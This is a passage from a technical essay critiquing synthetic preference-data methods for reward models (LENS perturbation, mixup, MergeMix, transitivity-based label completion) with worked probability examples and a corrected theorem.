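By this estimate, augmentation made the network worse at predicting what people chose, although the gold score at 2× rose from 1.43 to 1.86. The curves are rough fits, but both results can be true because log-loss heavily penalises confident errors, while picking the best of 16 responses depends only on their order. Copying each label and pushing winners away from losers could improve the order and still produce reward gaps much larger than the raters' choices support. Augmentation would then have created the strength of the preferences, even where their direction was right. Counting how often each network ranks the human choice first on those same test pairs would show whether the order had also improved,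 without requiring new labels.

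## Whether small moves in embedding space keep a preference intact

LENS depends on people's preferences staying the same when an embedding moves slightly. Tao and colleagues defend this assumption with two theorems. Theorem 1 limits how far the reward gap within a pair can shrink when the embeddings are perturbed. According to Theorem 2, a reward network trained on the enlarged dataset has a lower error than one trained on the human labels alone, provided there are enough of them. Theorem 1 is correct, but it is about a fitted reward function, not raters. The proof of Theorem 2 contains a reversed inequality.

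### What Theorem 1 guarantees for a pair

Let $e^+$ and $e^-$ be the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and let hats mark their synthetic copies. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$r^*(\hat e^+) - r^*(\hat e^-) \;\ge\; r^*(e^+) - r^*(e^-) - 2L_r\,(L_g t + \epsilon)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $r^*$ is the best reward function that a network of the chosen type could learn from unlimited comparisons of the original kind. The bracket, which is the farthest a copy can be from its original, has two parts. The autoencoder's reconstruction is within $\epsilon$ of the original embedding. The noise has length at most $t$, except with small probability. The decoder stretches distances by at most a factor of $L_g$, so noise of that length moves the decoded embedding by at most $L_g t$.

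The constants $L_r$ and $\alpha$ turn that distance into reward. They come from the smoothness assumption, known as Hölder continuity:

$$|r^*(e_1) - r^*(e_2)| \le L_r\,\|e_1 - e_2\|^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the reward changes by at most $L_r$ per unit of distance. A smaller $\alpha$ allows steeper changes over short distances. For two embeddings 0.01 apart, the rewards can differ by at most $0.01L_r$ when $\alpha$ is 1 and $0.1L_r$ when $\alpha$ is 0.5. In the worst case, the winner's reward falls by the maximum amount and the loser's rises by the same amount, which explains the factor of 2.

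For 16-dimensional codes and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula for $t$ gives about 6.4 times the noise's standard deviation, which is 0.64 or 0.064 depending on which of the paper's two noise settings is right. Tao and colleagues put $\epsilon$ at about 0.83 for 1,000 seed pairs, but this is an average squared error, and the theorem needs the largest distance. They don't estimate $L_r$ or $L_g$ in their checks, so we can't work out how much a pair's gap might shrink.

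Suppose the gap can fall by up to 0.5. A pair with a gap of 2.86, the average in Tao and colleagues' check, keeps a gap of at least 2.36, so the winner's choice rate falls from 95% to no less than 91%. But a pair on which raters split 55–45 has a gap of only 0.2. Under the theorem, the gap in its copy could be as low as −0.3, at which only 43% would choose the response labelled as the winner. LENS keeps the original label even if the preference reverses. Tao and colleagues list a large original gap among the conditions for a useful bound, so the bound doesn't protect near-tied pairs.

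Near-tied pairs also have the least reliable labels even before augmentation. When raters split 55–45, a single rater will pick the less popular response 45% of the time. Augmenting 8× then adds seven copies of that rater's label, whereas eight fresh raters would split 4.4 to 3.6 on average.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes a possible safeguard for training language models directly on comparisons. It replaces the yes-or-no label with an estimate $\hat p$ of the share of people who prefer the first response, and multiplies the reward difference inside the loss by $2\hat p - 1$. The multiplier is 0.9 for a 95% preference and 0.1 for a 55% preference, so near ties have little influence. The method needs $\hat p$ for each pair, which one human click doesn't provide. The experiments took their estimates from PaLM 2-L, a Google language model.

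### When one word changes the judgment

The function $r^*$ takes only embeddings as input. If two responses have almost the same embedding, a smooth $r^*$ must give them almost the same reward, even if following one of them would poison the reader. Tao and colleagues note that neural networks with bounded parameters are continuous, which makes smoothness a mild assumption about $r^*$, but it is a much stronger assumption about raters because they read the text.

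A small edit to a medical answer can matter a great deal. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, into answers written by a language model and left the rest of each answer unchanged. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers per answer. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the answers. They judged clinical importance and did not choose between responses, but a clinician who thinks an error would change the treatment would presumably prefer the answer without it.

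Text embeddings often change little when an edit alters a number or adds a negation. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on financial text and found that they generally captured numerical detail poorly, such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes a similar problem with negation to similarity scores that mostly reflect topic.

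*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which reversing a sentence's meaning moves its embedding less than changing its emphasis does. The original sentence says that funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Negating the sentence gives 0.98.

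For embeddings scaled to length 1, those similarities correspond to distances of 0.28 for the harmless edit and 0.20 for the negation. Suppose raters choose the correct statement over its negation 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.9. With $\alpha = 1$, any reward function that matches them needs an $L_r$ of at least 2.9/0.20, or about 15. If $L_r$ is 15 and copies lie as far from their originals as the harmless edit does, Theorem 1 allows a pair's gap to shrink by about 8, nearly three times the average gap in Tao and colleagues' check. A small $L_r$ would give a useful bound, but only for a reward function that gives a statement and its negation nearly the same reward.

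Two statements can be close in embedding space and still express opposite opinions. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) had GPT-4o write two variants of statements by participants in online deliberations. One variant reversed the stance but kept the wording, and the other changed the wording but kept the stance. One original statement argued that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Its similarity to the reversed variant was 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the variant that agreed with it. Across 875 such triplets, four encoders placed the agreeing variant closer to the original only 6% to 48% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

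Closeness does help predict preference in ordinary text. When Blair and colleagues sorted real statements by their similarity to a participant's own, approval was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar fifth than in the least similar. They explain both results by splitting similarity into a part due to stance and a part due to wording and style. People who share a stance often share wording, so in natural data the two parts usually rise and fall together.

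The encoders in these studies were mostly built for search and text matching. LENS uses the last layer of a chat model, which may separate a safe dose from a dangerous one more clearly. There is also evidence that embeddings contain information that similarity scores don't capture. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), which studies models that embed images and text together, found that adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. A reward network could learn to use that direction if enough comparisons depended on it.

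LENS, however, compresses the embedding first. Its reconstruction loss depends on distance, so the loss barely rises when the autoencoder drops a feature that hardly moves the embedding. Tao and colleagues did not test whether the compression preserves doses or negations.

If the details that decided a rater's preference survive only faintly in the embedding, noise can obscure them. Suppose a rater chose an answer with the right dose over one with the wrong dose, their codes are 0.1 apart, and the noise added to each code has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. In about 24% of the copied pairs, the noise reverses the order of the two codes along the line that joins them, but the label stays the same. Those pairs teach the reward network to prefer the wrong dose. LENS treats winners and losers separately, which may push the codes further apart and make reversals rarer, but it separates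 them using the label and need not use the dose at all.

A manufactured preference can arise even if raters never judged a wrong-dose answer. If a rater preferred a right-dose answer to a vague one, the synthetic copies of the winner fill the region around it, including where an unseen wrong-dose answer would lie, and every copy is marked as better than the vague answer. When a language model later writes the wrong dose, the reward network scores that answer above the vague one. Raters who noticed the mistake would not, so the preference is manufactured.

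Smoothness is still useful in some directions. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalises abrupt reward changes in tasks with a physical goal, and finds that the penalty helps mainly when getting nearer to a state means making progress towards the goal. For text, the corresponding case is a paraphrase. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs of leading reward models in ways that should not affect the ranking, and the models' accuracy sometimes fell well below chance. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one difficult set of chat comparisons. Part of LENS's benefit might come from the same kind of smoothing, but people can't read its synthetic embeddings to confirm that the meaning is unchanged, as they can with a paraphrase.

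Blair and colleagues' work suggests a more selective way to add noise. When they had votes on a topic, they learned which directions in the embedding predicted approval and discarded the others. In the example about religion and politics, the reversed statement's similarity to the original fell from 0.87 to −0.74, while the agreeing statement's similarity rose to 0.99. A developer could add noise only in the discarded directions, which would come much closer to leaving the preference unchanged, as augmentation requires, but this would take human votes on each topic.

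### The reversed inequality in Theorem 2

Theorem 2 compares two networks by their excess log-loss on new pairs, meaning how much worse they predict choices than $r^*$ does. One trains on $N$ human-labelled pairs. Its excess loss is at most $C_1\sqrt{D/N}$, where $D$ is about 4,099 and combines the size of the embedding with the confidence level. The other trains on $kN$ pairs, of which $N$ are original. Tao and colleagues bound its excess loss by

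$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{D}{kN}} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,B_0N^{-p}.$$

The first term is the error due to limited data. The second is the bias that enters because synthetic embeddings differ from real ones. It grows with the synthetic share of the dataset, and shrinks as $N$ rises because the autoencoder learns to reconstruct embeddings more accurately. Dividing this bound by the one for human labels alone gives

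$$R(k,N) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho N^{1/2-p}, \qquad \rho = \frac{B_0}{C_1\sqrt{D}}.$$

Augmentation improves the bound when $R$ is below 1. As $k$ grows, $R$ approaches $\rho N^{1/2-p}$. Tao and colleagues estimated $p$ at 0.26, and their other constants make $\rho$ about 0.37, so the condition for a benefit at large $k$ is

$$0.37\,N^{0.24} < 1, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad N < 66 \text{ approximately.}$$

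The appendix correctly derives $N^{1/2-p} < 1/\rho$ but then concludes that $N$ must be greater than the threshold, and that 66 original pairs are therefore enough to guarantee that some amount of augmentation helps. Because the exponent is positive, the inequality keeps its direction when solved for $N$. $N$ must therefore be below the threshold, and the guarantee covers datasets of 65 pairs or fewer.

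| Human-labelled pairs | $R$ at 2× | $R$ at 8× | $R$ as $k$ grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.67 | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| 50,000 | 3.17 | 4.66 | 4.92 |

Even with 30 human-labelled pairs, augmentation improves the bound only if it makes the dataset at least 24 times its original size. Tao and colleagues used between 100 and 50,000 seed pairs in their experiments, and throughout that range any amount of augmentation makes the bound worse.

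This is because the error from limited human data falls as $N^{-0.5}$, while the bias falls only as $N^{-0.26}$. As a developer collects more human labels, the bias therefore grows relative to the error that augmentation could remove. If the reconstruction error fell faster than $N^{-0.5}$, the exponent in $R$ would be negative and a minimum number of pairs would be the right condition, but the reconstruction error's measured rate is only about half that.

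Correcting the inequality doesn't fully repair the proof. The bias term assumes that the distance between a copy and its original shrinks as $N$ grows. According to Theorem 1, that distance comes from both reconstruction error and noise, and only the reconstruction error shrinks. The noise doesn't narrow as the dataset grows, so some bias would remain even with a perfect autoencoder. A developer could reduce the noise for larger datasets, but in the ablations, very narrow noise brought much less benefit.

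The proof also treats the $kN$ pairs as independent observations, although an original and its seven copies record only one choice by one rater. If the copies added no independent information, the term $1/\sqrt{k}$ would be 1, and $R$ would exceed 1 for every $N$ and every $k$ above 1. Copies can help only if they train the network to respect an invariance that raters really have, and Theorem 2 does not assume such an invariance.

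The paper's entry in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings lists no correction, and Tao and colleagues still claim a guarantee of better generalisation in the abstract. The flaw removes that guarantee and leaves the experiments as the only support for LENS, but it does not show that LENS does harm. Both expressions are upper bounds, and a network's real error may be far below its bound, so a ratio of 1.92 doesn't mean that augmentation nearly doubles the error, just as a ratio of 0.83 wouldn't have proved that it helps.

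### Mixing two examples

Mixup creates points between two training examples instead of perturbing one. For inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, it draws a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Applied to the rewards of two embedded responses, this assumes

$$r(\lambda e_1 + (1-\lambda)e_2) = \lambda r(e_1) + (1-\lambda)r(e_2).$$

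Perturbation only requires the reward to change slowly around a response, while interpolation requires it to change at a constant rate from one response to the other.

Interpolating between the rewards of two responses often misrepresents people's preferences. Suppose someone makes a legally doubtful request, and raters value both a full answer and a clear refusal at 1. They value a half-answer, which neither helps nor explains why not, at −1. If the half-answer's embedding lies midway between the other two, interpolation gives it a reward of 1. A reward model that learned this would predict an even split between the half-answer and the full answer, although only 12% of raters would choose the half-answer.

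Interpolation can also undervalue a compromise between two statements. Blair and colleagues model a participant's utility as the negative squared distance between a statement and the participant's ideal point, and they report that this describes real votes well. If a participant's ideal point is midway between two political statements, each one unit away, both statements have a utility of −1 and a compromise at the ideal point has a utility of 0. Interpolation assigns the compromise −1, so it predicts an even split between the compromise and either statement, but such participants would choose the compromise 73% of the time.

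Mixup has a further problem even if the reward is linear. Preference datasets contain choices, not rewards, so mixup has to average the choices. Suppose the first response's reward is 3 higher than the second's in one pair and 1 lower in another. A mix with 70% of the first pair should have a reward gap of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8, which corresponds to an 86% choice rate. But the choice rates for the two pairs are 95% and 27%, so the mixed label, averaged over many raters, is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 27%, or about 75%. Fitting that label gives a gap of only 1.1, which weakens a strong preference. This happens because mixup interpolates linearly in probabilities, whereas the Bradley-Terry model is linear in log-odds, making the two uncongenial in Meng's sense.

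### When a mixture lands on a real example

The harm done by a wrong interpolated label depends on what lies near the mixed point. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) studied this for image classifiers in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. Most blends of two photographs fall outside the set of valid inputs, which they call the data manifold. These blends have no true label for the synthetic label to contradict, so it only constrains the classifier where there are no valid inputs. But a blend of a handwritten "1" and a handwritten "5" can look like an "8". Mixup labels it half "1" and half "5", while real images that look the same are labeled "8".

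Guo and colleagues call this manifold intrusion. It causes underfitting because no classifier can fit both labels. On a reduced version of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, mixup with a badly chosen distribution for $\lambda$ performed worse than no mixup.

They also prove that the linearity assumption must fail whenever a genuine mix of two classes lands on the manifold. The proof assumes that each valid image has exactly one label, which makes any split label wrong. With preferences, however, an even split between two responses can be correct. A mixed response conflicts with real ones only if raters value nearby real responses differently from the interpolated figure, as they do with the half-answer. Such conflicts are harder to notice than a false "8", which anyone can see in the image.

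Guo and colleagues learn from the data which mixing proportions avoid intrusion. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) relies on mixing examples that are close together. Suppose the reward follows a parabola from 1 at the full answer, down to −1 at the half-answer, and back to 1 at the refusal. Interpolating between the two ends is wrong by 2 at the midpoint. Interpolating between two responses a tenth of that distance apart is wrong by only 0.02, because the error grows with the square of the distance. Closeness doesn't help when the reward changes abruptly. If a single digit separates a safe dose from a fatal one, the two answers are close together, but their midpoint is still meaningless.

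### Preference pairs from mixed images

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MergeMix*, use mixing to build preference pairs for models that answer questions about images. They start with an image, a question and a reference answer. They then replace part of the image with patches from another one, keeping the patches to which a vision model assigns the highest attention scores. The reference answer combined with the clean image counts as the winner, and the same answer combined with the mixed image counts as the loser. If $x$ is the clean input, $\hat x$ the mixed one, $y$ the answer and $\pi$ the probability the model gives to that answer, the preference part of the loss is

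$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid\hat x) - (1-\hat\lambda)\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer, $\beta$ is a scaling constant and $\hat\lambda$ is how much of the original image remains. The margin $1-\hat\lambda$ grows as the mixing changes more of the image, so the model must separate the two cases by more to reach the same loss.

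Unlike mixup, which blends the labels, this method always treats the mixed example as the loser, and interpolation determines only the margin. That label is right only if mixing makes the answer fit the image less well. Suppose the question is about the colour of a dog, and mixing changes the background but keeps all the patches showing the dog. "Brown" is then as good an answer as before, yet training lowers its probability for the mixed image relative to the clean one.

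The margin also assumes that the damage to an answer is proportional to the share of the image replaced. Replacing 10% of a photograph doesn't affect the answers to most questions, but it makes a question about a road sign unanswerable if the sign was in that 10%. Jin and colleagues draw $\hat\lambda$ partly at random before rescaling it, so two equally damaged images can receive different margins.

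The image is part of the prompt, so these pairs don't compare two responses to one prompt and have no target preference in the usual sense. A rater could still judge whether an answer fits the clean image better than the mixed one, which would test the labels, but nobody made such judgments.

MergeMix improved benchmark scores only slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning did. For LLaVA-7B, an open model that accepts images, fine-tuning raised the average over nine benchmarks from 65.57 to 66.31, and MergeMix raised it to 66.40. MergeMix's gain over fine-tuning was 0.50 points when training used half as many image tokens, and 0.41 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The choice of mixing method mattered more than whether mixing was used. With the full set of image tokens, preference pairs from plain mixup lowered the LLaVA average to 65.62, and pairs from a method that pastes in a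 resized image lowered it to 64.13.

The benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are correct, so they give little information about whether the pairs match anyone's preferences. Jin and colleagues do not mix text but suggest doing so in future work. MergeMix is evidence that carefully mixed images can serve as useful negative examples, but it does not show whether a point between two written responses has the value that interpolation assigns to it.

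### Conditions for each method

Local perturbation is safe for a pair if raters' preference between the two originals is stronger than any preference they would have between either original and the neighbours that the noise could reach. To check this, developers can ask people to compare real responses to the same prompt whose codes are about as close as a copy is to its original. If people often clearly prefer one to the other, the noise is too wide for that kind of prompt. Medical doses, legal deadlines and instructions containing "not" are obvious places to start. Near-tied pairs should not be augmented, and an original pair and its seven copies should each have a weight of one eighth, so that together they count as one human choice.

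Interpolation is safe if raters' rewards change roughly linearly from one response to the other, at least wherever real responses occur. Researchers can check this by finding real responses with embeddings near the midpoint and comparing raters' choices with the interpolated prediction. They should mix only responses with nearby embeddings, and average estimated reward gaps instead of yes-or-no labels. They should never mix full answers with refusals, because raters may like both and dislike everything in between.

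## Completing rankings by transitivity

If a rater prefers response A to B and B to C, a program can impute the label "A beats C" and add it to the training data without asking anyone. The inference is valid if preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. People can check the imputed label by reading the two responses, which they can't do with a perturbed embedding.

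### Getting several labels from one comparison

Two methods of this kind come from robotics, where people compare short clips of a robot's movements and the reward model scores clips instead of responses. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SeqRank. In its sequential form, a person compares each new clip with the one before it. As long as the clips keep getting better, or keep getting worse, the program can infer the order of every pair in the run. In its root form, the person compares each new clip with the best one so far. If the new clip wins, the program infers that it also beats every clip ranked below the previous best, but if it loses, the comparison yields only one label.

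The root form produces almost two labels per human comparison on average. If clips arrive in random order, the $n$th clip is the best so far with probability $1/n$, in which case it yields $n-1$ labels. The expected number is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}(n-1) + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\cdot 1 = 2\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big).$$

A hundred comparisons give about 192 labels. The sequential form averages 1.39 labels per comparison.

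Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, went further by building a complete ranking with a method called LiRE. A person compares a new clip with one from the middle of the list, then with one from the middle of the upper or lower half, and continues until the clip has a place. The person can also call two clips equal, which puts them in the same group. The program then uses the ranking to label every pair in the list. With 100 comparisons per list, LiRE produced 11.33 labels per comparison, so more than 90% of the labels were synthetic. The drawback is less variety, because 100 comparisons cover about 47 clips, while 100 separate pairs would cover 200.

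A ranking can also turn one mistake into many wrong labels. Suppose a list holds 40 clips, numbered from the bottom, and a new clip belongs just above clip 30. If the person wrongly prefers clip 20 to the new clip in the first comparison and makes no further mistakes, the new clip ends up just below clip 20. Its comparisons with clips 20 through 30 are then all labeled wrongly, and ten of those 11 labels are synthetic.

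### Results with simulated and human raters

In most of the experiments, a program acted as the rater and chose the clip with the higher true reward. Such a rater can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so these experiments measure how much inferred labels help when strict preferences are transitive. With the same number of comparisons, SeqRank's root form improved on independent pairs by 29.0% in walking and running tasks and by 25.0% in tasks such as opening a drawer. LiRE reached an average success rate of 75% across eight tasks with 500 comparisons, while an ordinary reward model trained on independent pairs reached 40%.

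Part of LiRE's gain comes from a second change, to the Bradley-Terry formula. Choi and colleagues replaced the exponentials with the rewards themselves, so the chance of choosing a clip is its reward divided by the sum of the two rewards. In a box-closing task, the ranking alone raised success from 10% to 23%, the new formula alone raised it to 11%, and both together raised it to 52%. In a dial-turning task, the new formula alone reached 77% success, and the ranking added only two percentage points.

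LiRE also tolerated noise. When Choi and colleagues randomly flipped up to 30% of the simulated rater's answers, LiRE's success rate fell less than that of independent pairs. In one task, LiRE with 30% of answers flipped outperformed independent pairs with none flipped. But random flips go in both directions and partly cancel out over many clips. A real cycle in people's preferences would recur whenever people compared the same kinds of clips, so more data would not remove it.

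The tests with people were small. One of LiRE's creators gave 200 answers per method on a button-pressing task. The success rate was 91% with LiRE, 74% with SeqRank and 43% with independent pairs, all using the new formula. Hwang and colleagues recruited 35 participants, five of whom trained a simulated running robot from scratch. The root form outperformed independent pairs by 47.7% in that test, and participants found it the least tiring. These tasks have an obvious goal, so raters have little to disagree about. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that transitivity can fail in real applications even when the labels contain no noise.

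More recent work tries to learn more from raters than which of two responses they prefer. *ResponseRank* (2025) learns from signs of how strongly people prefer a response. One variant matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on a standard benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs, although the time raters took to answer was useless as a signal. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) study what a learner gains when people choose among several options at once. They note that earlier theoretical guarantees for such feedback were no better than those for pairs, and sometimes worse.

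### Whether one person's choices are transitive

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles. He offered Harvard students choices among five gambles. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24, gamble e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24, and b, c and d lay between them at equal steps. The students saw the payoffs as figures but the probabilities only as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some students to choose the higher payoff when comparing neighbours, but the better odds when comparing a with e.

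Eight of 18 students showed this pattern in a screening session. Those eight then judged each pair 20 times over five weeks. One of them chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. A program completing this chain would add "a beats e", and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the first four percentages would predict that the student chooses a over e 99.7% of the time. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices. Afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

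Something similar could happen with text. Suppose each answer in a series is slightly less accurate than the one before but more pleasant to read. A rater might prefer each answer to the one before it, yet prefer the first to the last because the errors have become obvious.

Tversky had selected students who were likely to produce cycles. In a new group, 13 of 36 met the screening criterion with the same gambles, and only six did when he made the steps in probability larger. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reports that only one of the violations he found remained significant under a corrected statistical test from 1985.

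They also argue that someone's majority choices can form a cycle even if their preferences never do. In their example, an academic adviser always prefers the nearest of three meeting places, but teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, but over many weeks she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. When Regenwetter and colleagues allowed for such changes of ranking, only one of Tversky's eight students deviated significantly from transitivity. They repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people and again found only one who did.

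The dispute has continued. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people follow the kind of decision rule that Tversky proposed. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to separate real preferences from noise in two datasets, and concluded that a substantial share of the violations of transitivity were genuine.

Hwang and colleagues cite Regenwetter's paper in support of transitivity, but it doesn't support the labels that SeqRank infers. The adviser is rational, yet a program that inferred "A over C" from her usual choices would be wrong two thirds of the time. A reward model predicts how often people choose one response over another, so the inference depends on whether their choice rates are transitive.

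AI judges produce cycles too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more intransitivity than sampling noise could explain in every combination of model and dataset it tested. According to *ELSPR* (2025), cycles tend to arise when responses are almost equally good or have different strengths. Completing a judge's ranking can therefore add labels that the judge would not have given.

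### How strong an inferred preference should be

Even if an inferred label points in the right direction, it can overstate the preference. Suppose raters choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model adds the log-odds of the two links, which gives

$$P(A \succ C) = \frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 0.845.$$

If a developer decides each link by majority vote and enters "A beats C" as certain, the fitted model gives A a 92% chance of beating C, assuming all three pairs have equal weight. The model also raises the probability for each link from 70% to 78%, although raters judged those pairs directly.

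The overstatement disappears if the program infers each label from one choice from each of two raters. Both choices favour the order A, B, C 49% of the time and the reverse order 9% of the time. In the remaining cases the program infers nothing. So 84.5% of the inferred labels favour A over C, exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and the imputer and the reward model are congenial in Meng's sense. But the inferred labels add no information, because the comparisons of A with B and B with C already imply the same lead for A.

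Choi and colleagues attribute LiRE's success to the information rankings provide about the strength of preferences. They reason that if C ranks above B and B above A, people must prefer C to A more strongly than they prefer C to B. Psychologists call this strong stochastic transitivity. The weak version requires only that if a majority favors C over B and a majority favors B over A, a majority also favors C over A. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review that found little evidence against the weak version but plenty against the strong one. Inferring the strength of a preference is therefore riskier than inferring its direction.

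If we assume only that each rater has a consistent ranking, we can conclude much less from two 70% links, A over B and B over C. Each link has 30% of raters against it, so at least 40% agree with both and therefore prefer A to C. The true rate can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A majority for A is certain only if the shares of raters who disagree with each link add up to less than half. If the links are equally strong, each must exceed 75% in a chain of two and 87.5% in a chain of four.

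### When majorities form a cycle

Three groups of equal size can reach the lower limit. Each group below has a consistent ranking.

| Group's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, by two thirds | B, by two thirds | C, by two thirds |

Suppose two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Raters label only the first two pairs, and a program infers the label for A against C. If the program uses majority votes, it records that A beats C, which contradicts two thirds of raters. If it combines one rater's choice on the first pair with a different rater's choice on the second, four ninths of the combinations imply that A beats C, one ninth imply the opposite, and the rest imply neither, so 80% of the inferred labels favour A.

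Combining only choices made by the same rater gives a worse result, even though every inferred label then matches that rater's own ranking. Only raters in the first group prefer both A to B and B to C. Raters in the other two groups either choose B twice or reject it twice, so their choices don't show how they would compare A with C. All the inferred labels therefore favour A. This violates positivity, because raters who prefer C to A have no chance of contributing a label.

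Human labels on all three pairs would give the responses equal rewards, because each wins as often as it loses. With the 80% figure, the completed data instead give A a lead of 1.39 over C, while human labels on that pair alone would give −0.69. This preference is manufactured, and the training loss can't reveal it because the completed data fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar three-person cycle to show that the model can't represent some groups' preferences even when every member is consistent.

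Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that when the rankings of at least three raters come from a broad family of random models, the probability of a cycle quickly approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

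Most inferences can still be correct. If three raters rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or one in 18. Sixteen responses contain 560 sets of three, so about 31 would be cyclic. A label inferred from two majority votes would be wrong 15% of the time. Raters who share most of their tastes should produce fewer cycles, but questions of politics or style may divide them into groups like those in the table.

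### What the reward averages when raters differ

Differences among raters distort rewards even without a cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

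The Borda order may match no rater's ranking. Suppose 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats both B and C with 60% of raters, and B beats C with all of them. The average win rates are 0.60 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.20 for C. The reward model therefore ranks them B, A, C, which is neither group's ranking. It gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's.

Suppose that nobody judged A against C, and a program fills in the label. Since everyone prefers B to C, the program can only infer that A beats C, which 40% of raters would dispute. A's average win rate rises to 0.80, and its reward rises to about 0.4 above B's. The inferred labels have changed which response gets the highest reward by removing the minority's preference for C over A.

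Hidden context can seriously harm some users. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The few students who need the information lose far more than the majority gains.

They also tested for the problem on HH-RLHF, one of the datasets that LENS used. Some of its raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, but an ordinary reward model's training data doesn't show which criterion each rater used. After training on both sets of labels, such a model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to defeat safety training, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels alone.

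Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. Ranking responses by the low end of that range reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. But this method detects hidden context through disagreement in the labels. In the example above, 40% of human labels would favour C over A, but none of the inferred labels do, so completing the ranking removes the disagreement that the method relies on.

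### Pairs without a preference to recover

LiRE's other assumption is completeness, which means that a person who compares two options always prefers one or finds them equal. *CurmElo*, which presents a forced-choice ranking method, explains that a single utility scale can represent someone's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. The economist Robert Aumann dropped completeness in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) and showed that a utility function can still respect every preference a person has. However, an option's higher utility no longer implies that the person prefers that option.

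Being unable to choose between two options is different from finding them equal. Suppose a rater can't decide between a formal letter of condolence and a warm one. If the letters were exactly equal in value, correcting a comma in the formal letter would make it the better of the two. But many people would still be unable to choose after the correction.

LiRE gives the rater no suitable option for this case, so the rater may call the warm letter equal to both versions of the formal one. Transitivity then implies that the two formal versions are equal, although the rater prefers the corrected one. Even LiRE's simulated rater has this problem, because it declares a tie whenever two rewards differ by less than a threshold, set at 12.5 in the main experiments. It would call clips with rewards of 0 and 10 equal, and likewise clips with rewards of 10 and 20, but it would prefer the clip with a reward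 of 20 to the one with a reward of 0. LiRE could still place all three clips in the same group.

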